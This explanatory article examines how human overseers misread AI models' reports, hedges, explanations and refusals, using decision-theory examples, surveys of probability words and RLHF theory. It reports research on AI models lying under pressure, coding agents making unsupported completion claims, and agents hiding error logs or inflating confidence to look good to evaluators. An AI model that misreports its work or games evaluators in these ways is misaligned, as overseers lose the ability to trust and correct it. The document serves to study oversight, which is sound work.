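# How human overseers misread what AI models tell them

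## What counts as misreading a model

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity with two parts. People monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it, by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. In a hospital, for example, software may flag possible bleeding in a head scan while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses.

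Gaube and colleagues have in mind people whose organisation has given them this job. But a programmer without that title also oversees a coding agent (an AI model that edits files and runs commands by itself) when they give it a task and later read its summary to see whether the work is done. In this wider sense, an overseer is a person who uses a model's messages to decide whether to accept, check, correct or stop its work. An AI model in the same role is an AI overseer.

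Overseers seldom see a model's work itself, so they depend on four kinds of message: reports of work, statements of confidence, explanations and refusals. Developers rarely follow each step that a coding agent takes, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, so the agent's report often becomes the main account of what it did. A statement of confidence gives the degree of certainty in an answer, either as a number or through a hedge, a phrase such as "I think" or "possibly" that weakens a claim. People hedge out of politeness as well as doubt, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, so a reader has to guess which of the two lies behind a given hedge. Explanations give reasons for an output, and they include the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that some models write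 before an answer. In a refusal, the model declines a request. It may say "I can't help with that" because it lacks the ability or knowledge, because a rule forbids the request, or because it has ethical grounds for declining.

### From the model's state to the overseer's decision

Four links connect what goes on in the model to what the overseer does.

1. Judgement. The model arrives at a state: an answer held with some confidence, or a record of its own actions. This link fails when the model is mistaken.
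2. Wording. The model turns that state into a message. This link fails when the words do not convey the state.
3. Reading. The overseer forms a belief from the message. This link fails when the belief differs from what the message conveys.
4. Decision. The overseer acts on the belief. This link fails when the overseer understands the message and still decides badly.

A misreading is a gap between what a message conveys, given how the sender uses its words, and what the reader comes to believe from it. Suppose a model writes "probably" when it assigns its answer about a 60% chance of being correct. A reader who takes the word to mean 80% has misread it, even if most people would take it the same way. The definition assigns no blame, because someone could close the gap by teaching the reader or by changing the model's vocabulary. If the model uses "probably" regardless of its confidence, the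 word conveys almost nothing, and the fault lies in the wording, so the reader's mistake doesn't count as a misreading.

An honest message reports the model's actual state or actions as accurately as the model can, even if the model's answer is wrong. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, applies much the same standard to claims of completion. It counts a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradict it. A later failure on a hidden test does not by itself count against a report about the tests run during development.

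For statements of confidence, simple arithmetic describes the chain. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use "model confidence" for the probability that a model itself assigns to its answer being correct, and "human confidence" for the probability that a reader assigns to it. Call these c and h. Let t be the share of such answers that are in fact right, and v the confidence that the wording conveys. Then

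h − t = (h − v) + (v − c) + (c − t).

The left side is the reader's total error, and the right side divides it into errors of reading, wording and judgement. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy example in which the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, the reader gives it 0.95, and the answer is wrong. The difference of 0.49 is h − c, which combines the errors of wording and reading. The reader saw only an explanation of the answer, which may not have conveyed the model's uncertainty.

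The errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, is 80% confident, and words its answers as if it were 90% sure. A reader who takes that wording to mean 70% ends up with an accurate belief despite three errors.

### One report, four ways to fail

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair the billing code of a project with 400 automated tests. The agent changes one file, runs the 12 tests that exercise it, and truthfully reports, "all tests I ran pass." The programmer misreads this to mean that all 400 tests pass, and releases the change.

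Small changes to the story move the failure elsewhere. If the 12 tests had by accident run against an older copy of the file, the agent would be mistaken about its own repair, and even a perfect reader would come away with a false belief about the code. If the agent had run 12 tests and written "all tests pass", the programmer would have understood the sentence correctly and the wording would be at fault. And if the programmer understood that 388 tests never ran but released the change anyway, because the deadline was an hour off, the failure would be one of decision. (It might even be a fair gamble.)

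All four versions can end with the same fault in the live product, so the outcome doesn't show which step went wrong. A good outcome also doesn't show that the programmer read the report correctly. If the other 388 tests would have passed, the programmer still misread the report, but the mistake did no harm.

Misreading can also lower trust. Another programmer might read the same sentence and take "I ran" as a sign that the agent had avoided tests it expected to fail, when in fact it had picked the tests relevant to its change. The programmer would then throw away a sound repair and spend an hour redoing it.

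The words "I ran" signal a limit only to a reader who assumes that the writer had a reason to include them, since an agent that had run everything could have left them out. Some evidence suggests that people make this sort of inference less readily when the writer is a machine. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, showed 40 people three coloured shapes and a one-word message, supposedly from ChatGPT, meant to identify one of them. In the key cases the message, say "red", fitted both a red circle and a red square. The sender could have sent "circle" but could not send "square", so a reader who expects a helpful sender should lean towards the square.

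Participants divided 100 points between the shapes according to what they thought the sender meant. They gave the square-like target 60 points on average, while guessing between two candidates would yield 50. In an earlier study with the same task, people who believed the sender was an adult gave it 71, and those who believed the sender was a four-year-old gave it 57. Yet participants in the later study rated ChatGPT's ability to reason about such messages very highly. The samples are small, and the game is very different from a report on billing code, but the results show that people can interpret the same words differently depending on who they think sent them.

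### Neighbouring failures

Deception is a fault in a model's wording rather than its judgement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. In practice, the test counts an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. A model whose belief is wrong is inaccurate but can still be honest. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60), so better judgement did not come with more honest wording. Another model classifies the statements and no human reads them as part of the test, so even a perfect score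 would not show how a person would interpret them.

True sentences can also deceive. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so it would not count an agent as lying if it wrote "all tests I ran pass" to hide the tests it had avoided. The agent would still be deceptive, and an overseer who was fooled would believe what the agent intended, whereas in the honest case above the overseer added the belief themselves.

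A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's step-by-step account can be disconnected from its actual reasoning. If a model turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode but cites income instead, a loan officer who believes that income was the reason has read an unfaithful explanation correctly. The officer would misread a faithful explanation if, for instance, they assumed the one factor it named was the only one that counted. Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful" in another sense, for claims about finished work that the agent's records do not support. They found such claims in 37% of 435 sampled reports.

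Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what people do, regardless of what they understood. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces overreliance to the model (flattery, a confident tone), the system around it (an interface that never slows the user down) and the user (little time, little knowledge of the subject). Underreliance can come from overrating one's own skill or from holding the machine's past mistakes against it. Misreading the model is only one possible cause of either behavior.

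Counting how often people wrongly accept or reject AI advice does not explain why they do it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. We cannot tell from either figure whether anyone misunderstood a message. Good results are not proof of understanding either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference, and a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system gets good results without that ability.

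Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly. It lists this separately from enabling them to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output and to disregard or reverse it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) ties correct interpretation to "epistemic access", the understanding an overseer needs to make an informed decision, and treats the power to change the outcome as a further condition.

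An overseer who approves a change without opening the report has not misread it, because they formed no belief from it. Skimming is a borderline case. If an overseer misses the words "I ran" in "all the tests I ran passed" and wrongly concludes that the full test suite passed, that counts as misreading because the wrong belief came from the message. This is true even if the overseer needed more time to read rather than clearer wording.

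Models also misread people, but that is a failure of the model's judgement and a separate subject. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to a coding agent. In 27% of them, the agent had acted on a wrong interpretation of the request.

### Why honesty leaves the reading as it was

Much work on trustworthy AI aims at the first two links, by making models more accurate and making their words match their states. If that work succeeded, the agent would say "all tests I ran pass" instead of "all tests pass". But a programmer who takes both sentences to mean the same thing would still falsely believe the change had been tested, and would still release it.

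The agent probably should add that 388 tests did not run, but for clarity rather than because honesty requires it. Knowing where such additions are worth making requires knowing how people read the plainer sentence. Spelling everything out is also a drawback when time is short. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch the readings of four simulated drones while a voice assistant warned them of problems. They tested two versions of the assistant, both truthful. One named every problem in full, in order of appearance, and regularly ran out of time to speak. The other left out whatever a briefing should already have told the listener, so it might say "battery low" without the number of the drone.

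People found the intended problem after 95.3% of the shortened alerts, against 97.9% of the full ones from the same assistant. An honest message with a gap in it therefore need not mislead, as long as the reader knows enough to fill the gap. People also caught more problems overall with this assistant than with the other, 85.8% against 78.5%, but the two also differed in what they mentioned and when, so brevity alone may not explain the gain. When a shortened alert fitted two problems at once, people caught both only 70% of the time. The participants had fresh briefings and could check each alert against numbers on a screen, whereas the programmer with the billing code has neither a fresh briefing nor anything to check against unless somebody supplies them.

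Surveys that ask people what they take a fixed phrase to mean can isolate how people read a message. Experiments can do the same if they control both the model's state and its message, and record the reader's belief separately from any decision. Studies that record only decisions or outcomes, as most logs from working systems do, can show that oversight failed, but attributing the failure to misreading also requires evidence of what the overseer believed.

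## What theory predicts when an honest message is misread

Suppose an overseer can either accept each of a model's answers as it stands or check it first. Each check carries a loss of 1 and always finds any error in time to correct it. Each error the overseer accepts carries a loss of 4. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it carries an average loss of 4 × (1 − p), which is less than the loss from checking only when p is above 0.75.

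Half of a model's answers are right with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. The model honestly states the stronger answers plainly and hedges the weaker ones. Checking an answer carries a loss of 1, and accepting a wrong one carries a loss of 4. An overseer who had no such messages, but knew that 70% of all answers are right, would check everything, because accepting everything would carry an average loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. An overseer who reads the messages correctly accepts the plain answers, with an average loss of 0.4, and checks the hedged ones, with a loss of 1, so the average loss falls to 0.7.

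Now suppose the overseer passes over the hedges and takes every answer to be 90% safe. They accept everything and pay 1.2, which is more than they would have paid with no messages at all. (Their beliefs don't add up, since only 70% of the answers are right, and a tally of past errors would expose the mistake if anyone kept one.)

The harm from misreading a message depends on what the overseer would have done without it. If an accepted error caused a loss of 3 instead of 4, an overseer without messages would accept every answer, at an average loss of 0.9 per answer. An overseer who overlooked the hedges would also accept every answer, so the messages would do no harm, although reading them correctly would reduce the loss to 0.65.

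### Calibration, discrimination and readiness to reject

By the definition that Ulmer and colleagues use, a model is calibrated if 45 of every 100 answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.45 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of confidence ratings departs from this. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

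ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The overseer who ignores hedges puts all answers in one group, with a confidence of 0.9 and 70% right, so their ECE is 0.2.

An overseer who assigned 0.7 to every answer would have an ECE of zero but would not know which answers to check. This overseer lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence cut-off changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, 64% of right answers are plain and 83% of wrong answers are hedged. A correct reader therefore gives the right answer higher confidence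 in 54% of pairs and equal confidence in another 40%, for an AUC of about 0.74.

Both measures apply to the model's confidence and to the reader's. Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference in reliability between the two, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

Some experiments record only whether people accept or reject an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people tell right from wrong (sensitivity) from how readily they reject (criterion). It needs two numbers: the hit rate, here the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate, the share of right answers that they reject. Then

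sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a criterion of 0. A colleague who rejects 50% of wrong answers and 4.6% of right ones has the same sensitivity, but a criterion of 0.84. The colleague is just as good at telling the answers apart and much slower to reject. That reluctance could come from misreading the model as more confident than it is, or from an accurate belief that errors are cheap, so the criterion alone can't establish a misreading.

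### When a message is worth less than silence

The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is better than another for every possible user. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result as three equivalent conditions. Source A can be turned into source B by adding noise, a step known as garbling. Anyone with A can carry out every strategy that B allows. And everyone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, whatever their prior beliefs and stakes, likes A at least as much as B. Silence is the most garbled message of all, so it follows that a correctly understood message cannot hurt someone who decides alone. (In a game it can, because other players may react to what someone knows.)

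The guarantee fails once the reader misunderstands. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, expresses the value of a message to a possibly mistaken reader as its value to a correct reader, plus the loss that the reader's wrong prior beliefs would have caused without it, minus the loss from acting on wrong beliefs after it. In the opening example, the overseer starts with the correct 70%, so the second term is zero. The message's value is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, because the overseer's loss is 1 without the message and 1.2 with it.

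The middle part can make a message worth more to a mistaken person than to a well-informed one. An overseer who wrongly assumed at the start that 90% of the answers were right would accept every answer if the model sent no messages. Reading the hedges correctly would save this overseer 0.5 per answer, compared with 0.3 for a well-informed one.

Reading too much into a message is more dangerous than reading too little. Braghieri considers two possible states, such as right and wrong, and two messages. If the reader starts from the correct prior and moves in the right direction after each message, but no further than the message warrants, they never do worse than they would with no message, whatever the stakes. A reader who moves too far will do worse than with no message in at least some decisions, and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, adds that the possible loss has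 no upper limit. The overseer in the example could move only halfway from 0.7 towards the probability the model means, reaching 0.8 for plain answers and 0.6 for hedged ones, and still make every decision correctly.

Cautious readers can nevertheless lose from more detail. In Whitmeyer's example, a bet pays 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The claim starts at even odds, and a cautious reader moves only halfway from 50% towards the correct probability. If messages sort claims into those that are never true and those that are true 75% of the time, the reader reaches 62.5% for the second group, takes the bet and earns 5 on average. Finer messages might split the second group into equal halves that are true 62.5% and 87.5% of the time. The reader now reaches only 56% for the less likely half, turns down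 a bet worth taking, and earns about 4.6 on average. A model that grades its confidence more finely may therefore leave a cautious overseer worse off.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) generalises the point to anyone who follows a fixed rule that isn't the best one. Better data can hurt such people by pushing their beliefs into a range where the rule errs. Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover an overseer who reads the agent's report perfectly but misunderstands the test dashboard beside it. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, finds that any source can harm a person who misinterprets their other sources in certain ways.

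### Shifted meanings and merged meanings

Two overseers can lose the same amount for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One reads every statement as more confident than it is, always multiplying the odds by the same factor. If that factor is four, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.97. The other cannot tell a hedged answer from a plain one.

| How the overseer hears the messages | Belief: plain, hedged | Cost per answer | ECE | AUC |
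|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.74 |
| No messages sent | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shifted (odds four times too high) | 0.97, 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Merged (hedges heard as plain) | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reversed (hedges heard as the stronger) | 0.50, 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The shifted and merged readings lead to the same loss and have almost the same calibration error. Only the AUC distinguishes them. A conversion table fully corrects the shift. An overseer who learns that "sounds like 80%" means 50% will go back to checking the hedged answers and incur a loss of 0.7.

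No table can do this for the merged reading. It can only correct "sounds like 90%" to the average of 70%, which sends the overseer back to checking everything at a cost of 1. This removes the calibration error but doesn't restore the lost information. In Blackwell's terms, the reader has garbled the message, and *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that garbling can lower the expected payoff but never raise it. A table is similarly limited when a reader takes the same word to mean 60% one day and 85% the next, because it corrects the average but not the scatter.

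When an overseer reads different messages as meaning the same thing, the messages have to change. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) asks when a well-meaning sender can correct a biased reading by sorting what they know into coarser categories. This works completely only if the categories keep all the information the decision needs and lead the reader to the right action despite the bias. In the example, "check this" and "no need to check" would work, assuming the overseer reads them as different. But these labels suit only overseers for whom accepting an error is between 2 and 10 times as bad as having to check. Below that range the best policy is to accept everything, and above it to check everything. Braghieri also finds that this kind of repair works least well for the decisions in which information is most valuable.

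### What readers infer from a speaker's habits

A conversion table assumes that a given reader understands a word the same way in every context. *The Inferential Model of Human Communication*, a university textbook chapter, contrasts the traditional "code model" of communication with an inferential one, in which listeners work out what a speaker meant from the words, the situation and what they assume about the speaker. In the philosopher Paul Grice's classic 1975 account, people in conversation expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Someone who hears "some of the tests passed" therefore concludes that some failed, although the speaker didn't say so.

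Rational speech act models put this kind of pragmatic inference into numbers. The listener applies Bayes' rule to a picture of how speakers choose their words:

P(state | message) ∝ P(message | state) × P(state)

and the imagined speaker prefers words that would inform a literal-minded listener and take little effort:

P(message | state) ∝ exp(α × [ln L(state | message) − effort(message)])

Here L is what the literal-minded listener would believe, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best wording. A listener who reasons flawlessly can still misread a message if they are wrong about how the actual sender chooses words.

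Suppose a model hedges only when its confidence is below 0.4. Its unhedged answers are an even mix of 0.9s and 0.5s, so a missing hedge honestly conveys an average confidence of 0.7. But the overseer is used to colleagues who hedge four times out of five when their confidence is 0.5 and one time in ten when it is 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the overseer gives an unhedged answer an 82% chance of being a 0.9, and so an 83% chance of being right. That is above the 0.75 threshold, so the overseer accepts an answer that the correct figure of 0.7 would have led them to check, entirely because they misread the missing hedge.

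Length works in a similar way. A person who writes three paragraphs in support of an answer has spent effort on it, and listeners may reasonably take the effort as a sign of knowledge. For a language model three paragraphs cost next to nothing, and it can supply them for a guess. People who are unsure also tend to hesitate and restart, whereas a model's prose can be equally smooth at any level of confidence. (Steyvers and colleagues did find that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without any gain in accuracy.)

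Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that people also infer precision from the form of a number, treating multiples of five as approximate and a figure such as 52 as precise. A model that reports 52% confidence may be giving only a rough estimate, which the reader may take to be precise.

Readers might also treat hedged and plain answers alike because they are used to people hedging out of politeness. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status, such as a manager. An overseer who is used to deferential staff may have learned to ignore "I think" as a courtesy. If they do the same with a model that uses the phrase only when in doubt, they miss the one sign that they should check the answer.

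All these predictions assume that readers expect the same things of machines as they do of people. Mayn and colleagues' shape game, with ChatGPT as the supposed sender, suggests that they do so only partly. A reader who expects only literal meaning from the sender would not draw the false inference from what was left unsaid.

### How misreading feeds back into training

So far the model has been honest. Whether it stays honest depends partly on how people interpret its messages during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly.

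Suppose raters give a confidently worded answer a bonus b over a hedged version of the same answer, unless they catch an error, in which case they mark the confident version down by m. If they catch a share k of all errors, confident wording raises the expected rating whenever

b × [1 − k(1 − p)] > m × k(1 − p).

In the example, p is 0.5 for the weaker answers. If raters catch one error in five, confident wording raises the model's expected reward unless the penalty is at least nine times the bonus. With a smaller penalty, the model learns in training to state its weak answers as confidently as its strong ones.

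At that point the model is no longer an honest sender, and the failure is now in its wording rather than in how people read it. Its plain statements no longer indicate which answers to check. The raters' misreading therefore also hurts overseers who used to read every hedge correctly, with a loss of 0.7. They must go back to checking everything, which raises their loss to 1, or to 1.2 if nobody tells them that the wording has changed.

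Raters may mark down a hedged answer because they misread the hedge, or because they understand it and find the answer less useful. This may also apply to refusals. The reward is the same in either case, so a penalty alone does not show that raters misread the answer.

The penalty for hedging is well documented in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". All five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to hedging. The corrected models preferred direct answers on questions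 they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

Where a program can check the answers, designers can reward a model without relying on a rater's reading. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward answers only when its confidence is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). With λ set to 3, the threshold is 0.75, the same as the overseer's in the example. The scheme encourages abstaining, but it has no score for a hedged answer.

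Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a more general account of what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what happened. Their evaluator sees some observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about the events behind them, and compares two runs by their expected value under that belief. The probability of preferring run A to run B is

σ(β × [believed value of A − believed value of B]),

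where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking run. The training algorithm takes these choices as judgements of what really happened. Given enough comparisons, it learns to maximise how good the work looks.

Lang and colleagues then prove a theorem for the case where each state of the world always produces the same observation. They compare a policy, or way of behaving, that only appears best with a truly best policy that doesn't appear so. The first policy must make the evaluator overestimate its work by more than the second does, give up real value so that the evaluator underestimates its work less, or both. They call the first effect deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

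In both of their examples, what the agent learns depends on how the evaluator interprets missing log output. In the first, an agent can hide the error messages from a failed software installation. The more readily the evaluator assumes from an empty log that the agent never tried, the more the agent gains by hiding the errors. In the second, a successful installation is not logged by default. An evaluator who assumes that the agent skipped the step teaches it to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

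Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate this logic as an inequality. A worse policy can be chosen over the best one only if evaluators overrate it, relative to the best one, by at least as much as it is worse. In the running example, honest hedging is better by 0.5 per answer than uniform confidence that an overseer takes at face value. Training can therefore select uniform confidence only if raters overrate it by at least 0.5 more per answer than they overrate honest hedging.

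Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values who chooses by the formula above. They concede that real people don't behave this way, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. A more important limitation here is that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world, so they set aside the case in which a model tells the evaluator what it did. Applying their theorem to hedges and reports is therefore an extrapolation, but it seems fair because the argument depends only on an evaluator who forms beliefs from incomplete evidence and a training process that doesn't account for this.

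If designers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could sometimes correct for them. But if two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator, the feedback may not be enough to determine the value of each. In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, the correction led to the best policy in three of four cases.

Later work studies evaluators' beliefs directly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. If designers know the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can treat the approval as being for grasping instead of for the hand's actual position. Lang and Forré work out when this recovers the evaluators' true values, but using it in practice is still a proposal.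 *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem extends beyond partial views to any setting where evaluators are seriously uncertain, including about what will happen later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides some direct evidence that evaluators' beliefs matter. In its human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred.

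Better reading by raters would not guarantee honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every rating is correct. Such training is equally consistent with an agent that reports its beliefs and one that predicts what the evaluator would judge true, and the two can give different answers to questions the evaluator can't check. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent.

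### The rates that theory leaves open

Theory can show how much misreading it takes to make honest messages no better than silence. Suppose the overseer in the opening example misses a share q of the hedges and reads everything else correctly. The average loss is 0.7 + 0.5q, so honest messages beat silence as long as the overseer misses fewer than 60% of the hedges. If the loss from an accepted error is 8 instead of 4, the average becomes 0.9 + 1.5q, and missing one hedge in 15 removes the benefit.

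No formula gives the value of q, which could be 5% in one workplace and 70% in another. The same messages would then help the first overseer and harm the second. Theory also can't determine how far people shift the meaning of a given word, which messages they merge, or how many of the raters who mark down a hedge have misunderstood it. What readers take from a message probably differs from standard estimates of how much information it carries, which assume that it is read correctly. *Meaningful Information* (Braghieri, 2026) measured what readers took from signals in three empirical applications and found that the results could diverge sharply from those estimates.

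## Surveys of the numbers people hear in probability words

Asking people for a number is the quickest way to learn how they read "likely". In a typical survey, people see a probability word, alone or in a sentence, and give the percentage they think it conveys. Their answers show how much readers differ. If the researchers also know what percentage the sender meant, they can subtract it from a reader's answer to get the error of reading, h − v in the earlier notation. If each person rates several words, the answers also show whether that person distinguishes between them.

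One drawback of these surveys is that the question makes people think about a word they might pass over at work. Researchers ran such surveys about human senders long before language models existed, and those results give a baseline for the models.

### Intelligence officers and their readers

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the wording, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because the planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

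The board's disagreement matters more than the planners' surprise, because it means that the fault lay in the wording, before any outsider saw it.

Kent's remedy was a fixed vocabulary. The first version started with 11 phrases and assigned odds to them, which drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second started with the odds and had only five grades: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. Some colleagues laughed at the table, others opposed it, and Kent gave up on printing it in every estimate. Kent also saw that, even with a table, a writer who calls a 30% chance of something important "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

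In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts, who write such expressions, and 63 policy officers, who read them. The analysts were given 41 expressions and the policy officers a shorter list. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer. Sixteen expressions passed this test, including "probably", for which the most common answer was 75% among analysts and 70% among policy officers. Close to nine in ten people in each group came within 10 points of that answer. "Possibly", "we believe" and "serious possibility" all failed the test.

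Policy officers generally gave lower figures than analysts, such as 80% instead of 90% for "highly likely". But they gave a higher figure for "serious possibility", the opposite of what had surprised Kent. Wark gives the agreed range for "likely", a word that passed, as 60 to 80%, which includes the 75% threshold of the overseer in the earlier example. Two overseers with that threshold could both read "likely" within the agreed range, and one would still accept the answer while the other checked it.

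### The climate panel's official meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a table defining its probability words, so researchers know what the panel means by them. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered, and used a slider to give the probability they thought the panel intended, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

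Some participants saw the sentences with no guidance. Others could open the official table with a click. Two further groups saw a range of numbers printed beside each probability word, either the official range or a narrower one within it. The middle reader in each pair of groups gave these figures:

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without printed ranges | Median reading with printed ranges |
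|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed ranges, readers gave the extreme phrases values closer to the middle of the scale. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" had the same median, which looks like the merged reading described earlier. Of the people who saw no printed ranges, 64% put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order.

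The sentences themselves may be partly to blame. Three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in the claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. Readers could have the same difficulty when a model writes "it is unlikely that this change does not fix the bug".

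Suppose a coding agent writes that its change is "very unlikely" to break the login page, meaning a 10% chance. With the earlier losses of 1 for a check and 4 for an accepted error, the overseer should accept the change, at an average loss of 0.4. An overseer who reads the phrase as 33% will check the change instead and lose 1, so this misreading wastes effort but lets no error through.

Whether readings pulled towards 50% are otherwise harmless depends on the overseer's starting estimate. Someone who starts at even odds and hears "very likely" as 86% when the model means 95% moves in the right direction, but not far enough. By Braghieri's result, such a reader does no worse than if they had heard nothing. But an overseer who already trusts the model to be right 90% of the time would lower their estimate on hearing the same phrase, and Braghieri's result does not cover that case.

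Access to the official table helped only a little. Among people who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%, compared with 3% of those with no guidance. Printing the ranges beside the words helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%. People also gave narrower ranges of their own when the printed ranges were narrower.

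*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, repeated the comparison between the table and the printed ranges on a much larger scale, with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports almost 11,000 valid responses and says that people in every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for SciDev.Net, write that 27% of readings matched the official meaning with the table and 40% with ranges in the text. For "very likely", the share doubled from 19% to 38%.

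Most people's estimates still fell outside the intended range when it was printed in the sentence. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net that people may have let their own view of the event influence their estimates. Someone who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent may answer 70% after reading "greater than 90%", which reflects disagreement with the statement more than misunderstanding. Printing the ranges reduced the mismatch by 12 percentage points in the Illinois experiment and 13 in the multinational one, and that much, at least, seems to have come from not knowing what the words stood for. The total mismatch, 53% or 73%, therefore overstates misreading.

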